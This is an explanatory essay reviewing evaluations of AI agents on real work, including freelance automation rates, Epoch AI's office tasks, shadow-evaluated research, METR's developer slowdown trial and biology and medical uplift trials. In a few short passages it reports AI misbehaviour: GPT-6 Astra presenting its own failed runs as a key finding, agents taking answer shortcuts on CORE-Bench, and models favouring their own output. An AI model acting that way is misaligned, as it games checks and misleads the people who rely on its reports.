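When the index came out, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 covered only 218 projects because the US government had restricted access to the model before the evaluation was complete. Anthropic and OpenAI have since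 released stronger models than all three.

This leaves a lot of headroom, but with so few successes, small differences are hard to tell from chance. GPT-5.5 completed 15 projects and Opus 4.8 completed 20, a difference of about 0.9 standard errors. Fable 5 completed 38, and its lead over Opus 4.8 is about 2.5 standard errors, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

Some of the increase since launch comes from the set-up. The Center for AI Safety gave the three newer models better scaffolds (the software that supplies a model with tools and manages its work). It also added a second agent that criticises each draft until it accepts one or the budget runs out. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and the other two had $50, because at Fable 5's higher prices a $50 limit would have cut off too many projects. The results show what the best available systems can do, but not how much of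 the improvement is due to the models.

The index also tests whether METR's time horizon applies outside software. A time horizon makes sense only if models fail more often on work that takes people longer. Across the freelance projects, success rates were flat or rose slightly with human completion time. Models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they can finish some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours. The Center for AI Safety concluded that the time-horizon model fits its data poorly. A time horizon measured on software therefore doesn't carry over to remote work in general.

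Epoch AI's tests of its own office tasks give partial credit for work that is nearly good enough, which an automation rate does not. The tests follow a proposal in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* to pick tasks that people regularly do at work and repeatedly check how well AI does them. Epoch AI's staff judge the output by the standards they apply to one another, and a score of 100% means that handing the task over to AI would be fine. In October, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

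*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round with an average of 65%. But staff would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a colleague had submitted it. The 65% also doesn't mean that AI saves 65% of the labour, because models may meet the easy requirements and miss the hard ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget (the amount of text a model may produce) so low that 22% of its runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Whoever received that report would have to notice the mistake and rerun the experiment, however well the rest scored.

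A second round in November included newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score roughly the same on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for first attempts and miss the most important findings.

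The 17-point difference suggests that expert grading can still separate models when benchmarks can't. But it is weak evidence by itself, because with only 11 tasks, a single task that goes from complete failure to complete success moves the average by nine points.

The way Epoch AI chooses tasks also partly explains why none was fully successful. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the October evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing solved tasks keeps the test difficult, but the results on the remaining tasks don't measure what share of the organisation's work AI can already do. To measure that, Epoch AI would have to count the solved tasks too and weight every task by the staff time it takes.

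### Questions without a known answer

A freelance brief describes the finished product, but in research, part of the job is to work out what would count as an answer. To test this, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) introduced the "shadow evaluation" in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They give an agent the central question of a good but unpublished paper and ask the paper's authors to review what the agent writes. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same problem.

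The work is part of CRUX, a project that gives agents long, realistic tasks and studies in detail how they fare. In an earlier CRUX test, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 built and released an iPhone app by itself.

The two questions in this study came from submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the structure of the "personas" that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables has changed in character. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for its own running costs, and separate credits for experiments on rented processors. It could use the web and delegate work to other agents.

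The authors gave the first paper 2 out of 6, a "reject", and the second 1 out of 6, a "strong reject". Poor engineering did not cause the low scores. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing environments and reviewed the literature. The authors also found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas.

But the agents gave up those ideas too soon. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other project, the agent tested a few possible warning signals inside the model on small or artificial datasets, found none that worked, and wrote a paper arguing that no such signal offered an advantage. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims. Neither agent started again, although both had more than half of their $3,000 left.

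The authors' verdict may be biased. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. But some of the faults don't depend on taste. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, so NeurIPS could have rejected them without review. The agents' own AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections as the authors. The researchers had also helped the agents where they could, giving them an extra day and asking them to make the papers more readable.

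Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. This agent improved on the first attempt by finding a real dataset, but it spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days and again produced no new contribution. So the failures were not limited to one model or scaffold. They resemble what METR saw when it asked models to design new evaluations. The results don't cover Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's abilities in AI research.

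### Few tasks and fallible graders

Two papers are a very small sample. An agent that could answer half of all such questions well enough for publication would still fail on both papers a quarter of the time. By the usual 5% standard, the two failures alone cannot rule out a success rate as high as 78%. The reviews and logs make such a rate much less plausible, because they show low scores and similar mistakes in both projects.

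A shadow evaluation also can't serve as a fixed test for long. Once the paper is published, as the personas paper has been, later models can find the answer online or learn it in training. Researchers can repeat the method with new papers, but then they compare models on different questions.

Ordinary peer review would supply more papers and more graders, but the grades would be noisier. NeurIPS has twice had separate committees review the same submissions. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees reached different verdicts on roughly one paper in four, and a second round of reviewing would have turned down around half of the papers that got in. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances. Having the original authors review the work avoids both problems, but it may bias the grades and takes days of their time.

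Expert grading is expensive, so evaluators would like AI to do it. The Center for AI Safety tried using an agent to open the freelance deliverables and judge whether a client would accept them. It tuned the agent to match the 3.3% success rate that human graders had found for several older models, then used it to grade two newer ones.

| Models | Human graders | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Older models, used for tuning | 3.3% | about 3% |
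| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human graders did (rank correlation 0.90), but its grades would have greatly exaggerated the rate of progress. From the older models to Opus 4.8, the success rate rose by a factor of 2.5 when people graded the work and by a factor of six when the AI judge did.

This is probably because judging the work takes the same skills as doing it. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect it, and current agents are poor at that kind of work.

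The agents' own AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues were also too lenient, though less so. They never accepted a draft, but they mostly rated the papers "weak rejects", while the human experts were far more negative. Since both papers were bad, the study can't show whether those reviewers would have recognised a good one. Epoch AI's November test is another reason for caution, because the models preferred their own output to better human work.

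An AI judge may still be useful for ranking models between rounds of human grading. But human graders would have to recalibrate it for each new generation of models, which is when evaluators would most like to avoid human grading.

### What a saturated benchmark can still teach

Researchers can also learn more from a benchmark they already have. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did this in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* with CORE-Bench Hard, in which an agent must reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. When they began, the best agents were already close to the maximum score.

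They first read the logs of strong agents, using language models to flag suspicious steps. They found that 15 of the 45 tasks had errors. For example, some had wrong reference answers and others were impossible to solve. In 20 tasks, an agent could take a shortcut, such as reading a result already stored in a file instead of running the code. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to expose these flaws, so the benchmark's builders could hardly have found them at the start.

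Nadgir and colleagues then corrected or removed the faulty tasks and added ten new ones, for a total of 39. The best agent solved every task, and several others missed only one. Shortcuts alone therefore do not explain the high scores on the old version.

They also built a new set of 19 tasks, mostly from fields that the original left out, such as physics and engineering. Scores were again near the ceiling, which is some evidence that the agents had learned to reproduce papers in general rather than just adapting to the benchmark. But with 19 tasks, even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of 83%. The new set could have detected a collapse in performance outside the original fields, but it could easily have missed a ten-point drop.

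Scores on the corrected benchmark still differed greatly between scaffolds. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the tasks in Codex and 51.3% in CORE-Agent, the scaffold built for the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, did better in CORE-Agent, solving 100% there and 82.1% in OpenCode. Saturated top scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the same model will work for a user in different software.

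Agents with near-perfect accuracy still could not tell when they were right. In repeated runs of five agents, 93% of attempts succeeded, but the agents' average stated confidence was 32%. Their confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Someone who relies on such an agent has to check all of its answers or accept that about one in fourteen will be wrong.

The expert-graded tests above don't measure how much an agent like this helps a person once prompting and checking are included, because in all of them AI works alone. A client's rejection of a design doesn't show whether a designer could have repaired it in ten minutes, and METR's maintainers did not try to finish the patches they turned down. To measure this, Nadgir and colleagues ran a small randomised experiment in which people reproduced results from 20 machine-learning and social-science papers,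 either with an agent or without one.

Working with an agent cut completion time by slightly more than half, a speed-up of about 2x. The true effect is probably larger, because 20% of the sessions without AI hit the three-hour limit before the person finished, while every session with AI finished in time. For example, suppose four people without AI each need two hours and a fifth person would need six. The experiment records three hours for the fifth person, so the measured average is 2.2 hours instead of 2.8. If the average with AI is 1.1 hours, the measured speed-up is 2x and the true one is about 2.5x.

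If the agents succeeded as often on these papers as on the benchmark, a 2x speed-up means that prompting, waiting and checking took nearly half as long as doing the whole job by hand. Faster agents or answers that are easier to check could increase the speed-up, but a higher benchmark score could hardly do so because there were few failures left to remove. The estimate applies only to papers the researchers selected and to a job with a clear end point, and people who choose their own work may use an agent on quite different tasks.

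## How does a field experiment measure the effect of AI on real work?

METR's early-2025 trial is a useful model for field experiments on AI because the developers chose their own work. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, but this result applies only to the tools of the time. Becker and colleagues collected the data between February and June 2025, when the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR's follow-up with late-2025 tools pointed towards a speed-up instead, and today's models are several generations newer still.

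### Sixteen developers and their to-do lists

Becker and colleagues looked for regular contributors to large open-source projects through their own contacts, online forums and GitHub. Fifty-one developers filled in a survey, and the researchers picked about 20 who knew their projects well and had time to take part, 16 of whom supplied the final data. On average, they had worked on their projects for five years and made 1,500 commits (saved sets of changes). They ranked about third on average among their projects' contributors, according to Becker's *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality* (2025). METR paid them $150 an hour.

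Developers listed each task and estimated how long it would take before a coin flip decided whether they could use AI. Where possible, they split up tasks much longer than two hours. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. A fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten.

When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. In the recordings the researchers analysed, they prompted a model on about 84% of these tasks. The trial therefore measures the effect of access to AI, which is what an employer buys with licences, and it includes the tasks where developers chose not to use it. This makes a slowdown harder to explain, because people who know when AI helps shouldn't lose anything by having the option. Becker at first suspected a problem with the experiment.

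The developers reported how long they worked before submitting the code and how long they spent on any changes after review. They left out the days spent waiting for a reviewer. The researchers used the screen recordings to check the reported times and look for forbidden AI use. Labellers went through 143 hours of video and noted what the developer was doing, to within about ten seconds.

### From raw times to 19%

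A plain comparison of average times gives a larger slowdown, 34%, partly because the coin flips put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Before the assignment, developers had forecast that those tasks would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. A difference of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.28), but it still exaggerates the slowdown. Dividing 1.34 by 116/106 gives 1.22, so this crude correction alone reduces the slowdown from 34% to 22%.

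Becker and colleagues made the correction task by task, with a regression:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

Here T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the variation that the other terms leave unexplained. The coefficient δ captures how closely actual times follow the forecasts. The coefficient β is the average difference in log time between tasks with the same forecast, one with AI allowed and one without. Converting it back from logarithms gives the percentage change:

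S = e^β − 1

With β at about 0.17, S is 19%.

Adjusting for the developers' forecasts is safe because they made them before the coin flip, so the assignment could not have influenced them. Adjusting for something they reported afterwards, such as how hard the task had felt, could have removed part of AI's effect from the estimate. The forecasts also reduce noise. Their correlation with actual times was about 0.6, so they account for roughly a third of the variation. Removing that variation improves precision about as much as adding 50% more tasks.

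The 95% confidence interval runs from a 2% to a 39% increase in completion time, which is equivalent to working at 0.98 to 0.72 times the speed without AI. This range includes both almost no effect and a severe slowdown, but it excludes the gains that nearly everyone expected.

### Why the tasks had to come first

Most field experiments on programming measure output instead of time. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui and colleagues combined three experiments, at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large firm, that gave a random subset of developers an AI code-completion assistant. Across 4,867 developers, those with the assistant completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points. Peng (2024) registered the numbers of pull requests, commits and builds among the study's main outcomes.

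Splitting up work can inflate such counts, but it couldn't affect METR's result because the developers had fixed their task lists before they knew which tasks would allow AI. With AI allowed, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour of work. Because the work also took 19% longer, they wrote about 24% more lines per hour actually worked. If METR had measured lines of code instead of completion time, it might have reported a productivity gain, although the increase in lines was not statistically significant (p = 0.16).

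Even when the list of tasks is fixed, the size of each task can change. The extra lines could be wordier code, or extra features and tests that developers added because AI made them easy. In the second case, some of the extra time would have gone into better work. Becker and colleagues asked developers whether their tasks had grown when they used AI, and those who said yes were slowed down less than the others. That is evidence against this explanation, but it relies on the developers' own judgement of how their tasks changed.

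Comparing tasks of known difficulty also makes a small trial surprisingly precise. METR's 95% interval is 37 percentage points wide with 16 developers, while the interval around the 26% gain is about 40 points wide with thousands. The two intervals measure different things, but output counts vary so much between people that even a very large experiment can be noisy. The larger experiment does cover a wider range of developers, whereas METR's estimate may be fairly precise for its 16 and still be wrong for most others.

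Output counts can also reflect real work. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company that set out to double its merged pull requests per engineer and came close after ten months. The additional pull requests were larger than earlier ones, so developers were not merely splitting their work. But the number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled, and a count of merged changes doesn't include that added workload. He, Agarwal and colleagues call the count only a proxy for productivity.

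There is no standard measure of AI's effect on real work. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants and found 187 indicators of productivity or related outcomes. Even for task time, some studies timed the work and others asked people to rate how much faster they felt. As a result, reviewers can usually compare only the direction of an effect across studies, not its size. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) also concludes that no single outcome measures coding productivity.

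### A large gain on a small task

Giving everyone the same task avoids inflated counts. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers in 2022 to write a simple web server. They gave 45 of them, chosen at random, access to GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as the programmer types. The server only had to turn the text of a request into the text of a response, without handling any network traffic. The researchers timed each participant until their code first passed all twelve tests.

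Participants who finished took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it, a reduction of 56% (confidence interval 21% to 89%). Ten people with Copilot and 15 without it did not complete the task and the survey. If they were mostly slow programmers, leaving them out made Copilot look less useful than it was.

The 56% gain and METR's 19% slowdown don't contradict each other, because the studies measured different kinds of work. Peng and colleagues paid $160 for finishing within half an hour and $20 for taking more than two and a half hours, so participants had a strong incentive to hand in the first code that passed, and nobody had to maintain it afterwards. METR's developers were changing code they had known for years, and a colleague would usually review the result. Peng and colleagues did not measure code quality, and they warned that the gain might not carry over to other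 tasks. Even so, according to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), the 56% gain became the most-quoted productivity figure in the literature that the review covers.

### How fast people thought they were

Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and paid them for accuracy. The developers made their own forecasts for each task and, after the study, estimated the overall effect of AI.

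| Source of the estimate | Change in time | A 100-minute task would take | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics experts, forecast | −39% | 61 minutes | 1.64x |
| Machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% | 62 minutes | 1.61x |
| Developers, forecast | −24% | 76 minutes | 1.32x |
| Developers, afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes | 1.25x |
| Measured | +19% | 119 minutes | 0.84x |

The developers' belief after the study is the most striking of these, because they had already done the work. The evidence that they misjudged the effect is also stronger than the evidence for the slowdown. On the regression's logarithmic scale, the measured effect is about 2.2 standard errors from zero, but about 5 from what the developers believed. METR (2025) considered presenting the misjudgement as the main finding for this reason, and because it seemed more likely to apply elsewhere. It kept the slowdown in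 the headline because it trusted the measurement and did not want to play down a result that conflicted with its own benchmark research.

The developers ranked their tasks roughly correctly by how much AI would help, but they were too optimistic about all of them. On tasks where they predicted that AI would save at least a third of their time, it did not slow them down. The slowdown grew as the predicted saving shrank.

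The reason they remained optimistic is less clear. Nobody did the same task twice, so a developer who fixed a bug in 80 minutes with AI never found out that it might have taken 67 without it. Goedecke suggests in *METR's AI productivity study is really good* that working with AI takes less mental effort, which makes the time seem to pass faster and leaves room for other small jobs. The recordings showed somewhat more idle time when AI was allowed, and 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the study. But developers gave mixed answers when the researchers asked whether AI made the work take less effort.

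People sometimes underestimate AI's effect on their work. Participants in the web-server experiment thought that Copilot raised their productivity by 35%, well below the measured gain. But Wittig and colleagues found that studies of perceptions generally report more positive effects than studies with objective measures. Self-reports probably tend to overstate AI's benefits, but no fixed correction would turn them into measured effects.

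### What slowed the developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown. They judged that five probably contributed, six probably did not, and the evidence on the other ten was unclear. They relied on interviews, recordings and comparisons between small groups of tasks, and warn against putting much weight on any single comparison.

Over-optimism is the simplest of the five. Developers who expect AI to save time will keep using it on tasks where it doesn't.

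Those misjudgements wasted time because the AI's output was unreliable. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to it. When AI was allowed, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded the result and wrote the solution by hand.

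The other three causes are the developers' familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, and undocumented knowledge. Developers rated their experience with each type of task before the coin flip, and AI slowed them down more on the types they knew well. It could be very useful on unfamiliar ones. One developer thought it had saved him three hours with an unfamiliar feature of the version-control system Git. In large projects, AI sometimes edited unrelated parts of the code. It also lacked undocumented knowledge, such as the fact that an odd-looking line had to stay because older data depended on it.

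These three causes are hard to separate because an old, large project usually also has expert maintainers and many unwritten rules. Goedecke adds that most of the projects were libraries or compilers, which many other programs depend on, so they have higher standards than, say, a start-up's prototype. The age of the code still mattered with much newer tools. At the company that tried to double its output, He and colleagues found larger gains in repositories created since 2022 and hardly any in older ones.

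Waiting for AI to respond is one of the ten unclear causes, but it can't have been the main one, because it took up about 4% of the developers' time in the recorded tasks with AI. If that share holds for the whole trial, instant responses would have cut a 119-minute task to about 114 minutes, leaving most of the slowdown.

### Could the design have caused the slowdown?

Several checks in the paper test whether the result depends on how the researchers measured time or chose which data to include.

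| Version of the analysis | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 19% |
| Without 25 early tasks that the researchers randomised differently | 20% |
| Only developers who did not accidentally leave any tasks unfinished | 21% |
| Only developers who used similar editors with and without AI | 24% |
| Length of screen recordings instead of reported time | 25% (24% with reported time on the same tasks) |
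| One hour of post-review work added to unreviewed tasks in one group only | 14% or 23%, depending on the group |

The agreement between recordings and reported times is especially useful because developers who expected AI to help might have underreported their times when they used it. The researchers also found forbidden AI use in only 3 of 54 recordings, and at least one of those cases was apparently an accident.

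These checks don't change the fact that sixteen people can't represent all experienced programmers. An analysis that accounts for random variation in which developers took part gives a somewhat wider interval. Since the main interval starts at only +2%, it is less certain that there was a slowdown than the stable estimate might suggest. Becker says a study this small should change people's minds only modestly.

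One participant wondered whether bad luck explained the trial's result. He had estimated half an hour for one of his AI tasks and an hour for another, and each took more than four hours. Their combined overrun of about seven hours, spread over the 136 tasks with AI, adds three minutes to an average of about two hours, or 2.5%. He had also overestimated some tasks and underestimated others without AI, and he decided to trust the overall statistics more than his impression of a few tasks. A handful of such overruns could change whether the interval includes zero, but it would take many more to produce a 19% slowdown.

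Hourly pay gave the developers little reason to hurry. That would affect the comparison only if it slowed work with AI more than work without it. This is possible, because developers paid by the hour have less reason to do other work while an agent is running, but Becker saw nothing in the recordings that persuaded him this was happening. Paying for each finished task could have been worse, since developers might then have split their tasks or lowered their standards. Hourly pay is also closer to how most programmers are paid.

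Inexperience with the tools is harder to rule out as an explanation. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, although 93% had used language models. METR gave each developer a short training session and occasional tips. The tools slowed developers with previous Cursor experience about as much as the others, and nobody seemed to improve much during the first 30 to 50 hours. The participant who had wondered about bad luck found the agent easy to learn and doubted that inexperience explained the result.

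The paper originally showed a speed-up of about 25% for the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, and some readers took this as a sign that skill takes longer to develop. After publication, a second developer told the researchers he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. AI had slowed him down, and including him brings the estimate for experienced users to roughly zero. Two developers are too few to show whether hundreds of hours of practice would have helped. The trial also can't show what happens when a developer directs several agents at once, which few people did in early 2025.

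Finally, the tasks were shorter than the developers' usual work. Short, well-defined tasks should suit AI, but they also suit an expert who already knows the answer, so the direction of any bias is unclear. The trial also left out design discussions and reviewing other people's code, so its result applies only to the part of a maintainer's job that can be divided into two-hour tasks.

### How the benchmark scores could be right too

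In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's own benchmark tasks, so it seems odd that people with access to it would be slower on tasks that take them an hour or two.

METR gave 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects to an agent based on the same model, with no human help. The tasks had taken the original developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed those developers' tests 38% of the time (± 19 percentage points). That is close to the rate expected from its time horizon, so the real tasks were not unusually hard by the benchmark's standard.

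But when METR reviewed 15 of the agent's attempts by hand, none was good enough to merge as is. Even the four that passed all the tests lacked adequate tests of their own, and most also had documentation or formatting problems. The automatic score measured only part of what the projects required, as maintainers also found when they later reviewed SWE-bench patches.

METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one of these attempts acceptable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. Doing the whole task by hand would take 78 minutes, so the average attempt would save 36 minutes, before subtracting time spent prompting, waiting and reading the code. Incomplete code therefore explains why the gain was smaller than the benchmark suggested, but doesn't by itself explain a loss. The estimate may be too favourable to AI because METR's reviewers could compare each attempt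 with the finished human solution, which the developers in the trial didn't have.

Benchmarks and real work also differ in how often an answer must be right to be useful. A model that solves half the tasks looks impressive on a benchmark, but its user still has to check every answer. Becker suggests that developers might need answers to be correct 95–99% of the time before they could accept them quickly without much checking. This is a guess that the trial did not test, but it would explain how a benchmark score could rise a long way before users save any time.

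The human baselines also differ, because METR times newcomers to the code on its benchmark tasks, while the developers in the trial were experts. A model can complete a task that would take a newcomer an hour and still save an expert no time. Explaining the task to the AI is sometimes more work than typing the solution.

Benchmarks also treat each task as separate, whereas the steps in real work are often connected. Becker gives the example of a developer with two subtasks, where AI can do the first one faster but can't do the second. If the second depends on knowing how the first was done, the developer has to study the AI's work before continuing, so doing both by hand may be quicker.

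## Do trials outside software find the same gap, and how far do their results reach?

METR found a slowdown among expert software developers. Two large trials with non-experts, one in a biology laboratory and one on medical advice to the public, found a similar gap, which suggests that it isn't peculiar to those experts. In both trials, AI models did very well on tests of the relevant knowledge, but people who could use them did no better on the main outcomes than people who couldn't.

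### Novices in the laboratory

By early 2025, AI models were beating specialists on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to Luca Righetti of METR. Biosecurity researchers worried that such models could help beginners produce dangerous viruses, but it was unclear how much the models' advice would help in a laboratory.

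*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that Righetti worked on with Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI's effect on biological work. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates from the Boston area, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of these participants, 77 were randomly assigned to have the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone got the same five tasks, an equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instructions for the tasks themselves. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group they came from.

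The preregistered main outcome was completing three core tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

This result doesn't rule out an effect of AI. The interval includes a fourfold reduction in success as well as more than a doubling, and two more successes in the AI arm would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues estimate that a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, and it would have missed a tripling about one time in four.

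The trial had so little statistical power because the tasks were harder than the researchers had expected. They had assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. A trial with about 75 people per arm has a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. By the same calculation, detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take about 350 people per arm.

The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that uses the results on each task to inform the estimates for the others. The results suggest that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). If 20% of beginners succeed without AI, about 28% would succeed with it. Under the model, the probability that AI helps is about 85%, and a gain of more than 2.6 times is unlikely. The researchers devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so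 it deserves less weight than a preregistered one.

People with AI also got further through the tasks. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers monitored. That count overstates the evidence, because only people who pass one step can pass the next, so an early lead tends to persist. An analysis that accounted for the order of the steps gave an 81% to 96% probability of a benefit, depending on the task. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (p = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner.

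### What forecasters expected

The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. Before it was known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| Share completing the core tasks | Without AI | With AI |
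|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists, median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters, median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were furthest off on both rates, although with only 17 of them the differences between the groups are uncertain.

How far off the forecasts were depends on whether we compare success rates with and without AI by their difference or their ratio. The median forecasts imply a gain of 15 percentage points from AI. The measured difference was −1.4 points, with a rough 95% interval from −9 to +6, so a gain of 15 points is very unlikely. But the forecasts imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is inside the trial's interval for the ratio. The trial is therefore better evidence that few beginners can do this work than that AI doesn't improve their chances.

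Most forecasters changed their views only a little after learning the result. Among the 65 who then answered a second survey, the median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

### Why the models' knowledge didn't reach the bench

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because beginners learn manual techniques better by watching than by reading.

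Some participants may have used the models badly. Of those with AI, 40% never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to examine. But people who used AI more were not detectably more successful. The models would also often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", as Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, put it in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Beginners had little chance of spotting those answers, though an expert might have.

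### Medical advice to the public

The medical trial shows more precisely where the models' help failed. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 adults in the UK one or two of ten everyday medical scenarios. They had to choose a level of care, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they thought relevant. Three groups each chatted with a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Doctors had already agreed on the right level of care, and a second panel had listed the relevant conditions.

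When the models were given the full text of a scenario and worked alone, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as these people did, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Each group had 600 responses, so chance is unlikely to explain that difference.

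The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list. This favours answers that list more conditions, and participants named only 1.33 on average. The choice of care doesn't have this problem, and the gap there was about 12 percentage points.

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for the conditions that the models had mentioned, and found a relevant one in about 69% of conversations. Users scored roughly 60 percentage points lower than the models alone. About 26 of those points were lost because the model never mentioned a relevant condition, and about 34 because the participant left it out of the final answer.

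Users were partly responsible for the first loss. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information. But the models were also inconsistent. When two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss happened because participants couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were correct, so participants did little better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

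Tests without human users would not have revealed these problems. The researchers scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model got more than 80% on the questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients did better than real people, and they named the right conditions in different scenarios than real people did.

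### What changes when researchers set the tasks

Both trials are realistic controlled evaluations rather than field experiments in the strict sense, because the researchers chose the tasks. That let them give the models and the participants the same medical scenarios, and so show that the models contained knowledge that their users didn't get from them. Field experiments rarely allow that comparison, because each participant brings different work.

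However, set tasks leave out much of what people do when they have a real problem. A patient with a headache can answer questions about it that a written scenario doesn't cover, but may also be frightened or in a hurry. The participants were paid £2.25 and had neither the headache nor the fear. Real patients also decide when to consult a chatbot. The trial's result is an average over ten common conditions that doctors selected, and the average over the questions people actually ask could be higher or lower.

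The biology trial was easier than real life in some ways and harder in others. Participants didn't have to obtain equipment or materials, and they could do the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. But they couldn't ask another person for help or study at home. Researchers can't run a field experiment, because they can't randomly assign AI to people who are trying to cause an outbreak.

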